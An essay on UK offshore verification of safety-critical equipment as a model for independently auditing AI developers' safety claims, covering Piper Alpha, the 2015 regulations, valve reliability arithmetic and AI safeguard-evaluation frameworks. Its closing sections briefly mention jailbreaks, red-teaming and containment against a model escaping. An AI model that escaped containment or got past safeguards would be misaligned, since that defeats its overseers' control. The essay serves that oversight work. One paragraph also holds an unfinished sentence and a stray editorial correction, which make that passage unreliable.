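# Offshore verification of safety-critical equipment as a model for independent auditing of AI safety claims

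## How independent verification works on a UK offshore installation

Offshore verification is a legal arrangement in the United Kingdom for checking the equipment that protects an oil or gas installation against major accidents. The company legally responsible for the installation, called the duty holder, lists that equipment, sets a measurable standard for each item, and tests and maintains it. An independent and competent person, called the verifier, checks the list, the equipment and the duty holder's testing, and reports any problems. In practice, the verifier is an engineering firm. A government regulator oversees both and can shut the installation down.

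Companies that train the most capable AI models make comparable safety claims, such as that a filter blocks dangerous requests or that a test environment keeps a model off the internet. Outsiders have few settled ways to check these claims. The offshore scheme is a detailed answer to a similar problem and is about thirty years old. Much of its interest lies in small provisions, such as who is told about a failure and what happens when the verifier disagrees.

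### From certification to verification

When North Sea exploration began in the 1960s, the British government copied its onshore licensing rules and told companies to follow an industry code of safe practice. This approach quickly failed, as Paterson (2011) recounts in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*. The drilling rig Sea Gem sank in December 1965, killing thirteen people, and the inquiry that followed called for rules with legal force. Parliament passed an act in 1971 that let ministers write them. The full set took about eight years to produce, ending with the regulations on well control in 1980.

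The loss of the Sea Gem also led to certification, the forerunner of today's scheme. *Offshore critical barrier identification; management of their continuing suitability and their verification* (Potter and Holroyd, 2017) describes how the Department of Energy appointed six certifying authorities to assess whether each installation was fit for purpose and stayed so. The scheme was modelled on ship classification. Each duty holder chose and paid one of the six authorities, and the Department audited the authorities' work. Certification still missed serious faults. One floating rig's designers had advised leak detection, which would have revealed cracks running right through its critical members, but the rig operated without it because the duty holder did not understand why the system mattered.

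On 6 July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha production platform and killed 167 men. The immediate cause was a breakdown in the platform's permit-to-work system, which was meant, among other things, to let each shift know what equipment the previous shift had taken out of service. Workers started equipment that was still under maintenance, and gas escaped and exploded. The first explosion disabled emergency systems, including fire control. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, shared pipelines with Piper Alpha and kept pumping, which fed the fire.

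Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, criticised the operator for a superficial attitude to major hazards. He was about as critical of the Department of Energy, whose inspections he called "superficial to the point of being of little use". The division that did the inspections also issued exploration and production licences, so it had reasons to want production to continue.

Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. Responsibility for offshore safety moved to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Each operator now had to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its installation was safe enough to operate. The operator had to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluate the risks, show how it had reduced them, and show that its management system could keep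 them low. Cullen distrusted detailed government rules. In Paterson's account, he thought they encouraged people to comply rather than assess the risks in front of them, and dealt badly with accidents in which several components interact, as on Piper Alpha. Under regulations made in 1992, an installation could not operate until HSE had accepted its safety case.

HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, guidance for its inspectors on a later version of the rules, states that acceptance of a safety case "does not mean that the installation is safe". Inspectors judge whether the document contains a reasoned argument. They take "demonstrate" to mean show rather than prove, and they rely on what the duty holder has written. A separate check is therefore needed to establish whether the valves and pumps offshore match what the safety case says about them.

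Cullen had recommended that certification run alongside the safety case for a time, and that the regulator then decide certification's future. After consultation, the regulator replaced it with a duty to have critical equipment independently verified. Richardson and Bowker's *Assurance and Verification Practitioner's Guide*, a paper from the engineering consultancy Atkins, traces this duty to 1996 regulations that required an independent and competent person to verify the equipment at every phase of an installation's life. The duty holder appoints that person.

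This change was limited, because duty holders had already chosen and paid their certifying authority under the old system. It made them responsible for the checker's competence too. The Department of Energy had vouched for its six authorities, but each duty holder now has to find a competent verifier and answer to the regulator if it chooses badly. The firms doing the checking hardly changed. Potter and Holroyd, who both worked for HSE, counted four main verifiers in 2017, all of them former certifying authorities.

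The scheme spread after the Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. The British industry's trade association told Parliament that verification made such an event less likely in UK waters, and a 2013 European directive then required verification throughout the EU. Britain implemented the directive through *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, which remain in force with amendments.

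### What the 2015 regulations require

Verification starts with a list of the installation's safety-critical elements, which the duty holder must record in writing. The regulations call them "safety and environmental-critical elements", since the 2015 version added environmental harm. A part of the installation belongs on the list if its failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or if one of its purposes is to prevent one or limit its effects. A pipe full of high-pressure gas would qualify on the first ground and a fire pump on the second. The definition expressly includes computer programs. A major accident is, roughly, a fire, explosion, loss of well control, structural failure or similar event that kills or seriously injures people or has significant potential to. The term also covers major environmental damage resulting from such an event. The verification scheme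 also covers some fire-detection, firefighting and escape equipment that is not on the list.

The duty holder then has to invite a verifier to comment on the record, and must note any reservation that the verifier expresses about it. This early step deserves more attention than it usually gets, I would say the regulations' authors thought so too, 

(Correction: delete the unfinished sentence above that begins "This early step". It makes a claim about the drafters that no source supports. The paragraph continues here.)

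The invitation lets the verifier object to omissions from the list, which testing the listed items would not reveal. Potter and Holroyd give an example of the danger of such omissions from around the time of Piper Alpha. The stability assessment of the rig Interocean 2 considered generic damage from ship collisions, but the rig sank under tow after the towline parted and shifting cargo sheared off deck vents that led to a very large central space.

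The next step is the verification scheme, a written plan of what the verifier will examine. Either the verifier draws it up or the duty holder does in consultation with the verifier, and the duty holder must again note any reservation. Under Schedule 4 to the regulations, the scheme must cover the principles for selecting a verifier, the information the verifier will receive, the nature and frequency of examination and testing, the records, how findings reach an appropriate level of management, and the arrangements for review. For a production installation, all this must be in place before the design is complete. The scheme then runs for as long as the installation exists.

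Under the scheme, the verifier examines the equipment, testing it where appropriate, and reviews design documents, certificates and work in progress. It reports its findings and recommends remedial action. The duty holder must take "appropriate action" and record it, but may solve the problem differently from how the verifier proposed. The verifier also reports any failure by the duty holder to keep to the scheme's standards. Regulation 9 requires the verifier to send this report to the duty holder, but not to the regulator.

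A verifier who disagrees cannot stop production, but the duty holder must formally take responsibility for proceeding despite the objection. The duty holder must keep the verifier's reservation on file at an address the regulator knows. It must also send a statement with its safety case that its record of critical elements and its maintenance scheme are or will be suitable, and it must consider the verifier's reports and reservations before making that statement. Potter and Holroyd add that a letter of reservation could count as a significant change to the case for safety, which would require the duty holder to resubmit the case.

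The 2015 regulations set two conditions for independence. Verifiers may not consider anything they are or have been responsible for, or anything on which their objectivity may be compromised. They must also be separate enough from the management system responsible for the equipment to stay objective. Neither condition covers who pays the verifier, which is an obvious source of bias. To be competent, a verifier must have enough technical ability for the task and, if it is a firm, enough qualified people. The duty holder must also give the verifier the information and authority to do the work.

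The duty holder remains legally responsible throughout. HSE told its inspectors that the verifier had no duties of its own under the 2005 rules, and the 2015 regulations also place the verification duties on the duty holder. A duty holder can defend itself in court by proving that somebody else's default caused the offence and that it took all reasonable precautions. The prosecutor can then charge that person, who might in principle be the verifier.

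### Assurance, verification and the regulator

Step Change in Safety's *Assurance and Verification practitioners' guide 2018* (2018) describes assurance as what the duty holder does to confirm that its critical elements are and remain suitable. Verification is the independent check on that process. For example, a technician might time how long a valve takes to close as part of assurance, and a verifier might watch that test, or read five years of results and ask why one is missing.

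The verifier samples the company's work rather than repeating all of it. HSE's *Verification that safety critical elements are 'suitable' at the commencement*, also written for the 2005 rules, says the verifier should examine enough evidence, in its own judgement, to be confident that the duty holder's process would produce a nearly error-free element. Sampling therefore tests both the equipment and the company's way of finding faults in it. The same guidance says that verification covers suitability as well as maintenance, contrary to what some duty holders had assumed. A perfectly maintained pump is unsuitable if it was too small from the start, and the performance standard may go out of date as knowledge and technology change.

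Potter and Holroyd call the whole arrangement a "line of sight". An inspector should be able to trace an event that could start an accident through the safety case to the equipment that guards against it, then to that equipment's performance standard, the company's tests and the verifier's checks. If any of these connections is missing, the later work may be done carefully and still miss the hazard.

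For oil and gas, the regulator is HSE acting jointly with the Secretary of State. It can refuse a safety case, direct the duty holder to revise one, and suspend it if the revision is unacceptable. The installation may not operate during a suspension. The regulator can also prohibit operation if it considers the proposed measures against major accidents insufficient. Inspectors can serve improvement notices, which require a company to correct a breach, and prohibition notices, which stop dangerous work. Conviction on indictment carries up to two years in prison, a fine or both. A duty holder may appeal to the Secretary of State against many of these decisions, but the decision stands during the appeal.

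HSE inspectors can take action over weak verification itself. HSE's examples include an inadequate written scheme, safety-critical elements left off the list, a verifier who lacks competence or independence, and missing records.

### A performance standard for a shutdown valve

A riser is the pipe that connects a seabed pipeline to the installation above. An emergency shutdown valve in the riser cuts the installation off from the pipeline's contents. Piper Alpha needed this isolation when neighbouring platforms kept pumping. *Learning from the Causes of Failures of Offshore Riser Emergency Shutdown Valves* (Goff, 2016) sets out the legal duty to fit such a valve in every riser with an internal diameter of at least 40 millimetres on a pipeline with major accident potential. The valve must be as far down the riser as is practicable while staff can still inspect and test it safely.

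Richardson and Bowker explain the usual headings for a performance standard. Functionality is what the element must do. Availability is the proportion of time it must be ready, and reliability is how likely it is to work on demand. Survivability is its performance after a fire, explosion or other accident, and interaction is its dependence on other systems. They recommend setting the standard, the assurance and the verification side by side, so that readers can see which requirement each check belongs to. An illustrative version for a gas riser might read as follows.

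| Heading | Standard for the valve | Duty holder's assurance | Verifier's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Closes within 60 seconds of the signal; leaks no more than 1 standard cubic metre of gas a minute once shut | Yearly closure and leak tests, with measured results | Witnesses some tests and reads the records of others |
| Availability | Ready to close whenever the riser holds gas under pressure | Log of every period when staff override or isolate the valve | Compares the log with maintenance records |
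| Reliability | Average probability of failure on demand no higher than 1% | Failure history and calculation | Repeats the calculation and looks for overdue tests |
| Survivability | Stays shut through an hour of fire | Fire-test certificates and inspection of fireproofing | Examines both |
| Interaction | Closes on a signal from the shutdown system, and closes by itself if signal or power fails | Test of the whole chain from gas detector to valve | Witnesses the test and checks that each linked system has its own standard |

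Goff found that UK duty holders most commonly use a closure standard of 60 seconds. The leakage figure comes from older guidance that is no longer binding. HSE's *Riser emergency shut down valve (ESDV) leakage assessment* sets no fixed limit and lets each duty holder work out how large a leak its installation could safely control. The calculation may count automatic systems and well-maintained fireproofing, but not water deluge or hoses operated by hand. HSE also suggests setting lower thresholds for action, for example investigating at 25% of the limit and requiring repair at 50%. For the valve above, those thresholds would be 0.25 and 0.5 cubic metres a minute.

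The reliability line needs some arithmetic. A shutdown valve spends nearly all its life open, and one that has seized open looks just like one that has not. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. Suppose such failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour and that only a test, every T hours, reveals them. At time t after a successful test, the chance that the valve has already failed is about λt. That chance rises from zero to λT just before the next test, so its average is half the final value:

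$$PFD_{avg} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

PFD stands for probability of failure on demand. At an illustrative rate of 2 failures per million hours, with a test every year (8,760 hours), the valve's average PFD is 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.9%, which meets the 1% standard. If the crew skips a test, the interval becomes two years and the average rises to about 1.8%. The valve is corroding no faster, but it now misses the standard because a fault can go undetected for twice as long. A verifier should therefore treat an overdue test as a finding even if the valve later passes.

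The illustrative rate is at least plausible. Goff estimated about 5,500 tests in UK waters over seven years, at two per valve per year, with 68 failures, or 1.2%. If each test caught the faults of the preceding six months, that implies nearly 3 failures per million hours. This figure is rough because the valve count dates from 2003 and companies reported few failures before mid-2009. The formula also requires that λT is small, that the test reveals every fault, and that repair follows promptly. A leak test at far below working pressure does not reveal every fault, even if the records are in order.

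### From a failed test to a repair

Suppose the valve takes 95 seconds to close at its yearly test. The technician should write down the time, because recording only "pass" or "fail" loses information. Goff recommends recording measured values for this reason. If the valve had taken 41, 47 and 56 seconds in earlier tests, it would have passed each time, but the rising times would have given warning that it was slowing.

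The duty holder must now decide whether the installation can keep running with a critical element that does not meet its standard. Richardson and Bowker advise asking whether enough other barriers remain, and note that a total shutdown may occasionally be necessary. If continued operation significantly increases the risk of a major accident, the 2015 regulations require the duty holder to reduce that risk as far as is reasonably practicable, by suspending the activity if necessary, and to notify the regulator within 24 hours of taking such measures. The failure is separately reportable to HSE as a dangerous occurrence, even though it happened in a test, so the regulator can learn of it without hearing from the verifier.

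As a shortcut, the crew can work the valve back and forth, grease it, and retest it until it closes in 50 seconds. More than a quarter of the failed valves in Goff's study went back into service after this kind of treatment, and in 2008 HSE's *Pipeline Riser emergency shut down valves* criticised staff for retesting valves until they passed. The first result is the one that matters, because in an emergency the valve gets one attempt after months of standing still. A proper repair starts with finding the cause. If the crew finds corrosion in the actuator, the device that drives the valve, they replace the damaged parts, check similar valves, and test again.

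The verifier then examines the original result, the explanation of the cause, the repair and the retest. It might report that the repair is sound but that two similar valves still need inspection. The duty holder would have to act on the report and record what it did. The person who examines the valve is not allowed to repair it as well. HSE's guidance allows one company to do both jobs only if strong management systems keep the two independent.

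Suppose the duty holder is short of offshore crew and proposes to revise the scheme so that the valve is tested every second year. The verifier can cite the 1.8% and record a reservation. The duty holder may still adopt the change, but it must keep the verifier's note. An inspector who reads the note can ask for the analysis that justified the longer interval. If there is none, HSE can serve an improvement notice, or a prohibition notice if it sees a risk of serious personal injury.

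## What offshore verification has found and missed

In the valve example, an inspector could act on the verifier's written objection. There is little evidence on whether this happens often enough to make installations safer.

HSE funded *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification* (RR397) to measure the effect of verification directly, by comparing its costs and benefits with those of the certification regime it replaced. The researchers used a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened if the old Certificates of Fitness had continued after 1996. The difference between that estimate and what actually happened would have been the value of the change.

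They could not complete the comparison because they lacked the cost data for a meaningful calculation and could not separate the effects of verification from those of other changes at the time. Better records might have solved the first problem, but the second resulted from how the reform was introduced. The government had brought in safety cases only a few years earlier. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) lists further rules from 1995 and 1996 on management, fire and explosion, and the design of installations and wells. Low oil prices were also leading companies to cut staff and maintenance. The new duty applied across the industry, so no group of installations stayed under certification for comparison.

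The researchers turned to interviews with people involved in the scheme, which they used to compare the two regimes subjectively and make recommendations to HSE. Interviews can show where a scheme is awkward to work with, but not how many fires it prevented, because people can't observe fires that didn't happen. RR397 therefore provides no measured evidence for or against the scheme's effectiveness.

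### Key Programme 3

HSE's inspectors produced harder evidence between 2004 and 2007 through Key Programme 3 (KP3). The programme examined how companies managed and maintained their safety-critical elements, though it was not designed to grade verifiers. Powell (2008), as head of HSE's Offshore Division, explained the concern in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*. Companies had cut maintenance during the 1990s, much of the equipment had reached or passed its intended life, and equipment failures had killed two people in 2002. Verification had been compulsory for about eight years when KP3 began, so the installations inspected should already have had a working scheme.

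According to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*, an inspection team usually consisted of two specialists from different disciplines and a regulatory inspector. They asked standard questions onshore and offshore and scored each topic green for compliance, amber for an isolated failure or incomplete system, and red for a major failing. They also scored the condition of the plant and the results of system tests on individual critical elements. A committee later gave each topic on each platform a single colour.

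The programme covered nearly 100 installations run by 33 duty holders. Offshore Technology, an industry news site, reported that this was about 40% of the roughly 250 platforms in UK waters, and that nearly 60% of installations fell below the desired standard for the physical state of their plant. According to SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009), HSE also found backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance. *UK's HSE criticizes North Sea energy structure* (Izundu, 2007) reported that HSE warned companies they faced closure or prosecution if they did not improve.

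The 60% figure describes the general condition of the plant, not the share of critical elements that would have failed in an emergency. Powell wrote that companies had reasonably good control of the main structures and of the main pipes and vessels holding oil and gas, but that smaller parts such as valves were still deteriorating. He was particularly worried about the deluge system, which sprays water over a fire, and about the doors and ventilation of the temporary refuge, where the crew shelters. All of these had been problems at the time of Piper Alpha.

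Much of the criticism was directed at senior managers, many of whom made poor use of the data on their equipment and gave maintenance too little priority. The figures they received dealt more with injuries to individual workers than with the warning signs of a major accident. Powell also noticed that managers faced more pressure over costs than over risk. Financial analysts regularly compared companies' costs, which pushed costs down year after year, but nobody made similar comparisons of risk.

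He wrote much less about verifiers. He said companies needed to work better with them and draw on their skills and knowledge, which implies that useful advice was going to waste. By contrast, in *Major Hazard (Asset Integrity) Key Performance Indicators in use in the UK*, Lauder (2012), a policy manager at the trade association Oil & Gas UK, called KP3 a wake-up call for the regulator as well as the industry, because it revealed shortcomings that had gone undetected. Anyone copying the scheme would need to strengthen companies' obligation to respond if managers ignored verifiers' reports of decay, but change the checks themselves if verifiers never saw it. KP3 did not establish which happened, and later evidence suggests some of both.

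HSE's *Key programme final reports* records that in July 2008, at a parliamentary debate marking twenty years since Piper Alpha, the responsible minister asked HSE to review what the industry had done since KP3. In April 2009 the trade association reported that compliance on management systems had risen from 60% to 80% in two years, according to Oil & Gas IQ's *Asset integrity management in today's UK industry*. HSE agreed that conditions had improved, but its review, quoted in Energy Voice, found that companies were still not getting the full benefit of their verifiers' work. For some critical elements, verifiers could not check performance properly because the standards were not measurable. The improvement was probably due mostly to pressure from the regulator, since it followed a threat of closure and companies were still making weak use of verifiers.

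In KP3's one comparison between groups, ten mobile drilling rigs did better than fixed platforms on most topics, though not on the maintenance of critical elements. Powell suggested this might be because the rigs were simpler, they had a resale value worth protecting, ship classification required regular inspections, and clients audited them before and during hire. Ten rigs are too few to separate these explanations. The client audits are still interesting because a client can hire another rig if it dislikes what it finds, while a verifier can only object in writing.

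### Starting from the accident

In the inspection pilot that Potter and Holroyd described in 2017, a team of HSE specialists began by looking for two or three severe events specific to the installation. They read its safety case, performance standards, written verification scheme and verifier's reports. They preferred events where the reasoning seemed to have a gap, the hazard crossed the boundary between two engineering disciplines, or a recent change might have introduced a new risk.

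An experienced inspector ran the discussions, usually two per case, and looked for connections between the specialists' concerns. The team then briefed the inspector responsible for the installation, and specialists joined the visits to the verifier and the duty holder when useful. Potter and Holroyd call the style of these visits "coaching". The inspector asked open questions and let people explain how their safeguards worked, which is a good way to find out whether they understand them.

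Suppose the event is a crane dropping a load onto a gas riser. The inspector might ask where the safety case deals with it, which equipment prevents it or limits the damage, what that equipment must achieve, and what the verifier last examined. If the duty holder has since moved the lifting area closer to the riser, the crane's test certificate may still be in order, and the verifier could go on approving certificates for years without asking whether the riser now needs better protection.

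The pilot's main finding was that verifiers did not always have an up-to-date view of the whole chain from accident scenario to test. Potter and Holroyd conclude that without that view, a verifier cannot comment on whether the list of critical elements is complete. This gap is serious because commenting on the list is the verifier's first job under the regulations.

It is not known how common the gap is. The paper gives neither the number of installations nor a failure rate. The team also chose scenarios where it already suspected a weakness, which is sensible for finding faults but would make any percentage misleading. Potter and Holroyd say that the method consistently improved understanding and reduced risk, but they publish no measurements to support this. Their work does establish that the problem still existed about twenty years after verification began.

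### How verification stays on paper

Paper verification means checking that records exist and are complete, but not that the safeguard works. People can honestly do all the work the scheme requires and still learn little about the equipment.

Problems often begin with the performance standard. KP3's inspectors found companies using one standard for all their installations, even where the systems differed, and many standards had no measurable pass mark. A requirement that a deluge system provide "adequate coverage", for example, is almost impossible to fail. Powell's example of a good criterion was a maximum closing time for a valve, which the valve fails if it closes even a second late.

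A precise standard can still be unsuitable for the place where it is used. Potter and Holroyd give the example of early North Sea designers, who borrowed an approach from the Gulf of Mexico without properly appreciating how the two environments differed. Too many structures then developed fatigue failures (cracks from repeated loading). An inspector who compared those structures with Gulf practice could have approved them all. HSE's *Effective implementation of offshore verification requirements* (2012), which draws on its inspections of verification between 2007 and 2010, therefore recommends setting measurable criteria specific to the installation and its hazards, and tying each of the verifier's checks to one of them.

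Verification can also miss a hazard when the equipment list is incomplete, because every item on the list may still pass. The stability assessment for the Interocean 2, for example, left out the kind of damage that sank it. The rig was lost before verification existed, so the case illustrates the mistake but is not evidence that a verifier made it. More recently, in *Lloyd's Register Next-Generation Verifiers* (Lloyd's Register is one of the main verification firms), Nawaz, Matellini and colleagues found that lists of critical elements were still generic, even though each installation had its own safety case. They also surveyed 30 verifiers, who reported that duty holders seldom involved them in preparing risk assessments or investigating incidents. A verifier who first sees the list after others have finished the analysis will find it harder to notice what they left out.

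In the same survey, about 73% of respondents disagreed that verification firms used a comprehensive method to review performance standards, and the study concluded that the firms relied heavily on experience. Nearly 97% said duty holders had no influence over what they inspected or reported. This is somewhat reassuring, but the respondents were judging their own independence.

Testing a safeguard is also more trouble than reading about it. Testing a deluge system means soaking part of the platform, which takes preparation, and a mistake can shut down production. Nawaz and colleagues studied verifiers' findings from 20 installations between 2015 and 2019. On ten occasions the verifier could not witness the deluge test or had to leave it until the next visit. Verifiers were due to witness these tests every 12 to 36 months, so one postponement could leave a long gap. KP3 had found that companies'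 own tests too rarely ran a system all the way from the detector to the final action, which matters because a detector, a control panel and a valve can each pass separately and still fail to work together.

### Findings that keep coming back

On the 20 installations in the Lloyd's Register data, verifiers made 132 recommendations about deluge systems, 163 about ventilation and 42 about refuge doors, the same three systems that had worried HSE in KP3. Nawaz and colleagues examined in detail the 104 deluge recommendations that did not concern fire pumps, about one per installation per year. The same nine types of problem recurred, including blocked nozzles, poor water flow and corroded pipework. About a third of the 104 concerned postponed work or inadequate records.

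On this evidence, verifiers can find real faults. On Piper Alpha, half the deluge nozzles in one module were blocked, and the government's inspector did not know that the problem affected several modules. A verifier today reviews the deluge records and has a good chance of spotting such a pattern. In the Lloyd's Register sample, the response to findings failed. Duty holders dealt with each one as it came up, and similar faults returned on the same kinds of equipment.

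The grading system may make this easier. Verifiers grade their findings from 1 to 3. Lauder explains that a level 3 finding prompts a letter of reservation or concern to the duty holder. Level 2 usually means that a single performance standard has not been met. Only one of the deluge recommendations reached level 3. A nozzle that keeps blocking after it is cleaned can therefore produce years of level 2 findings without a letter that might alarm senior managers. Nawaz and colleagues suggest combining repeated findings into one at level 3, which seems right. However, their sample was small, and their employer sells both verification and the software that held the data.

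HSE had already recommended something similar. In its 2012 guidance, it asks companies to set deadlines for repairs, investigate the root causes of significant failures, and send disputes with the verifier to senior management. After KP3, the industry also created a way to count findings. By 2012, 21 companies covering more than 80% of installations were voluntarily sending Oil & Gas UK counts of their level 2 and level 3 findings, including overdue ones. Lauder's figures show 10 or 11 level 2 findings per installation each quarter in 2009, and 8 or 9 from the start of 2010 to early 2011. Level 3 findings also fell.

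A fall in the number of findings is hard to interpret. The equipment may have improved, or the verifiers may have searched less thoroughly, and some findings concern administration rather than equipment. Nawaz and colleagues argue that a verifier who pursued the basic weaknesses in a company's assurance would at first raise more level 3 findings. A company that rewards its managers for a low number of findings could easily discourage this work.

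The regulator has continued to find overdue repairs. In 2023, The Press and Journal's *HSE documents lay bare alarming safety failings in North Sea* reported on 28 inspection letters that HSE had sent to companies since the previous October. HSE raised serious issues on 15 installations, and some installations each had thousands of hours of safety-critical work outstanding. HSE had warned the industry in 2018 that safety standards were stagnating. It then inspected the safety leadership of 13 production operators between January 2022 and May 2024, according to HSE Review's *Offshore industry engaging on an unprecedented level, says UK HSE*. These are the regulator's observations, so we cannot tell from them whether verifiers had already raised the same problems.

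### The spread of verification after Macondo

Other governments still took an interest in the model. The British trade association credited verification with making another Macondo less likely in UK waters, but it was giving evidence on the future of deepwater drilling in Britain and had an interest in sounding confident. Only three years had passed since KP3. The claim also treats different protections as one. HSE's guidance for inspectors describes a separate legal requirement for independent people to examine wells, which might do as much to prevent a blowout as checks on the rest of the installation.

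The European directive of 2013 is a stronger endorsement because it made verification compulsory. Legislators evidently thought the design was sound, but adopting it did not test whether it worked. Thompson and Taylor, two consultants in Aberdeen, pointed out that the UK safety case rules had grown from 17 regulations to 41, apparently without a thorough review of how much the existing ones reduced major accidents. They also worried that safety cases of 800 pages or more had become box-ticking exercises. Their complaint is mainly about safety cases, but it is relevant to verification because verifiers have to trace hazards through documents of that length.

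After studying Macondo, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates accidents, recommended a similar design for American offshore rules. The rules would require a written list of safety-critical elements, with a performance standard for each under the same five headings as in Britain. The CSB went further than the British rules in some respects. Its list would include operational and organisational safeguards as well as equipment. The regulator would set the criteria for a verifier's competence and independence, and companies would report their verification schemes to it. The recommendation is the considered judgement of accident investigators about what was missing in the Gulf of Mexico and, like the directive, contains no measurement of accidents prevented.

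The most promising evidence of verification's effect comes from figures on escapes of oil and gas. According to Lauder's data, major and significant releases in UK waters fell by about two-thirds, from 148 in 1996 to 51 in 2011. The records begin in the same year as verification, so there is no earlier trend to compare. HSE also investigated every reported release during a campaign in 2000 and 2001, and KP3 followed soon afterwards. Progress then stopped between 2006 and 2008, according to the HSE review quoted by Energy Voice, although verification was in force throughout. The scheme may well have contributed to the fall, but nobody can say how much.

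The absence of another disaster is weaker evidence than it sounds. Nawaz and colleagues write that UK waters have had no reported major accident since 1992. Gas production began there in 1967, and in the 25 years to 1992 there was one disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. Suppose that the underlying rate, *r*, was therefore one in 25 years, and that such disasters strike independently of one another. The chance of having none in *t* years is then:

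$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-rt}$$

For the 27 years from 1992 to 2019, this gives a probability of e^(−27/25), or about 34%, of a record this clean even if nothing had improved after Piper Alpha. The rate is only a guess, since it rests on a single event. Nawaz and colleagues also mention five more recent major releases of oil or gas, any of which could have caused a major accident.

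## Naming an AI developer's critical safeguards and setting standards for them

Offshore verifiers had trouble when the list of critical equipment was incomplete or when a standard had no measurable pass mark. Anyone who checks an AI developer's safety claims faces the same two problems. The developer has to say which safeguards matter and how well each one must work. Two proposals from 2025 deal with parts of this. Neither copies the offshore scheme, but they include some of the same solutions.

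### The UK institute's principles

In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers a five-step process for showing that their safeguards against misuse work. The institute, a government body that tests AI models and their safeguards, consulted developers while drafting the principles.

The developer begins by stating a requirement. Many companies already have a usage policy that forbids customers from using a model for cyberattacks, for example. The institute suggests rewording this as a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model. A company could enforce the original ban by closing the attacker's account afterwards, but under the new wording the attack itself counts as a failure of the safeguards. The requirement should also specify which kinds of attackers the safeguards must stop, since a filter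 that stops a curious student may not stop a well-funded laboratory.

The developer then writes a plan that lists its safeguards. Some, such as a filter on the system's answers, make it hard to get harmful output. Others keep dangerous people from using the system, and others keep the rest of the safeguards effective over time. The developer then gathers evidence that the safeguards work. It might hire people to attack them (red-teaming), or run automated attacks and tests on stored prompts. The institute wants third parties to gather some of this evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered.

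The developer also plans regular reassessment after release, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards). Finally, it uses the evidence and the plan to justify its claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will keep meeting it. The institute sees value in having third parties criticize this justification and perhaps in publishing a redacted version. The AI Security Institute's later *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces an example safety case to help developers use their test results in decisions.

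Most of this has an offshore equivalent. The requirement serves as a performance standard, and the reassessment plan resembles the part of a verification scheme that sets how often equipment is tested. The list is weaker than its offshore counterpart because it covers only misuse and leaves out security against theft of the model. The offshore definition also includes any part whose failure could cause a major accident, whatever its purpose. For an AI developer, that might include the network boundary around a test environment.

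Outsiders also have less say over the list of critical safeguards than an offshore verifier, who comments on the equipment list at the start. The institute mainly brings in third parties to handle evidence and review the final justification, and it accepts that developers may withhold commercially sensitive details from some of them. A reviewer who sees only part of the list will struggle to notice missing safeguards.

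The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, the paper behind the process, is intended to make these evaluations more standardised and rigorous, and comes with a template of questions. The institute lets each developer decide what counts as a pass, so two developers could answer every question and still set themselves requirements of very different strictness.

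### Deriving a pass mark from the risk

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to work out what standard a safeguard should meet, drawing on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the team were at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation.

Setting standards for safeguards starts with a risk tolerance, the most risk that anyone should accept. Ideally a regulator would set it, as the US aviation regulator does when it limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. The developer then chooses key risk indicators, measurable signs of danger such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. It pairs each with a key control indicator, a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. For a filter against misuse, the control indicator might be the number of jailbroken interactions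 per month.

Under each pair, if the model's hacking score reaches a set level, the matching safeguard must reach a set level too. The developer's risk tolerance and the hacking score together determine the minimum standard for the safeguard, so a more capable model needs better safeguards to stay within the same tolerance. If the developer cannot reach the required level, Campos and colleagues say it must pause development until it can.

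In their fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must protect it from theft to "security level 3", a grade on an existing scale. The aim is to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They want control indicators for containment (keeping the model from being stolen or escaping) and for deployment (preventing misuse once people can use it). For very capable models they add "assurance processes", a different use of "assurance" from the offshore one, meaning methods that could show that a model able to cause harm won't do so. They say nobody had yet demonstrated such a method that gives strong guarantees.

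A key control indicator with its threshold is close to a line in an offshore performance standard, and deriving it from the risk resembles the way duty holders calculate leakage limits for riser valves. The offshore calculation is better founded, because engineers can estimate the size of a gas fire from the leak rate, while there is no accepted model for estimating deaths from the number of jailbreaks. Campos and colleagues admit that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given threshold keeps risk within the tolerance. For now, a numerical standard for an AI safeguard would rest largely on expert judgement.

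### Which published safeguards have numbers

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked for thresholds of this kind in the safety policies of twelve developers, scoring each policy against 65 criteria adapted from Campos and colleagues. The median total was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI. On measurable thresholds for safeguards against misuse, no company scored above 10%. None had committed to a threshold such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

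The totals warrant some caution because SaferAI scored companies against its own framework and had helped one of them, G42, write its policy. The researchers also scored written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. But it is easy to check whether a policy contains a number, and the current Anthropic and OpenAI policies support the researchers' finding on this point.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, lists the company's protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. They include "classifier guards" (filters that block dangerous exchanges), access controls that exempt trusted users from those filters, red-teaming, a bug bounty for outsiders who find jailbreaks, threat intelligence and security controls. An offshore list would separate the filters and access controls, which are safeguards, from red-teaming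 and the bounty, which are ways of testing them, much as a valve is separate from its closure test.

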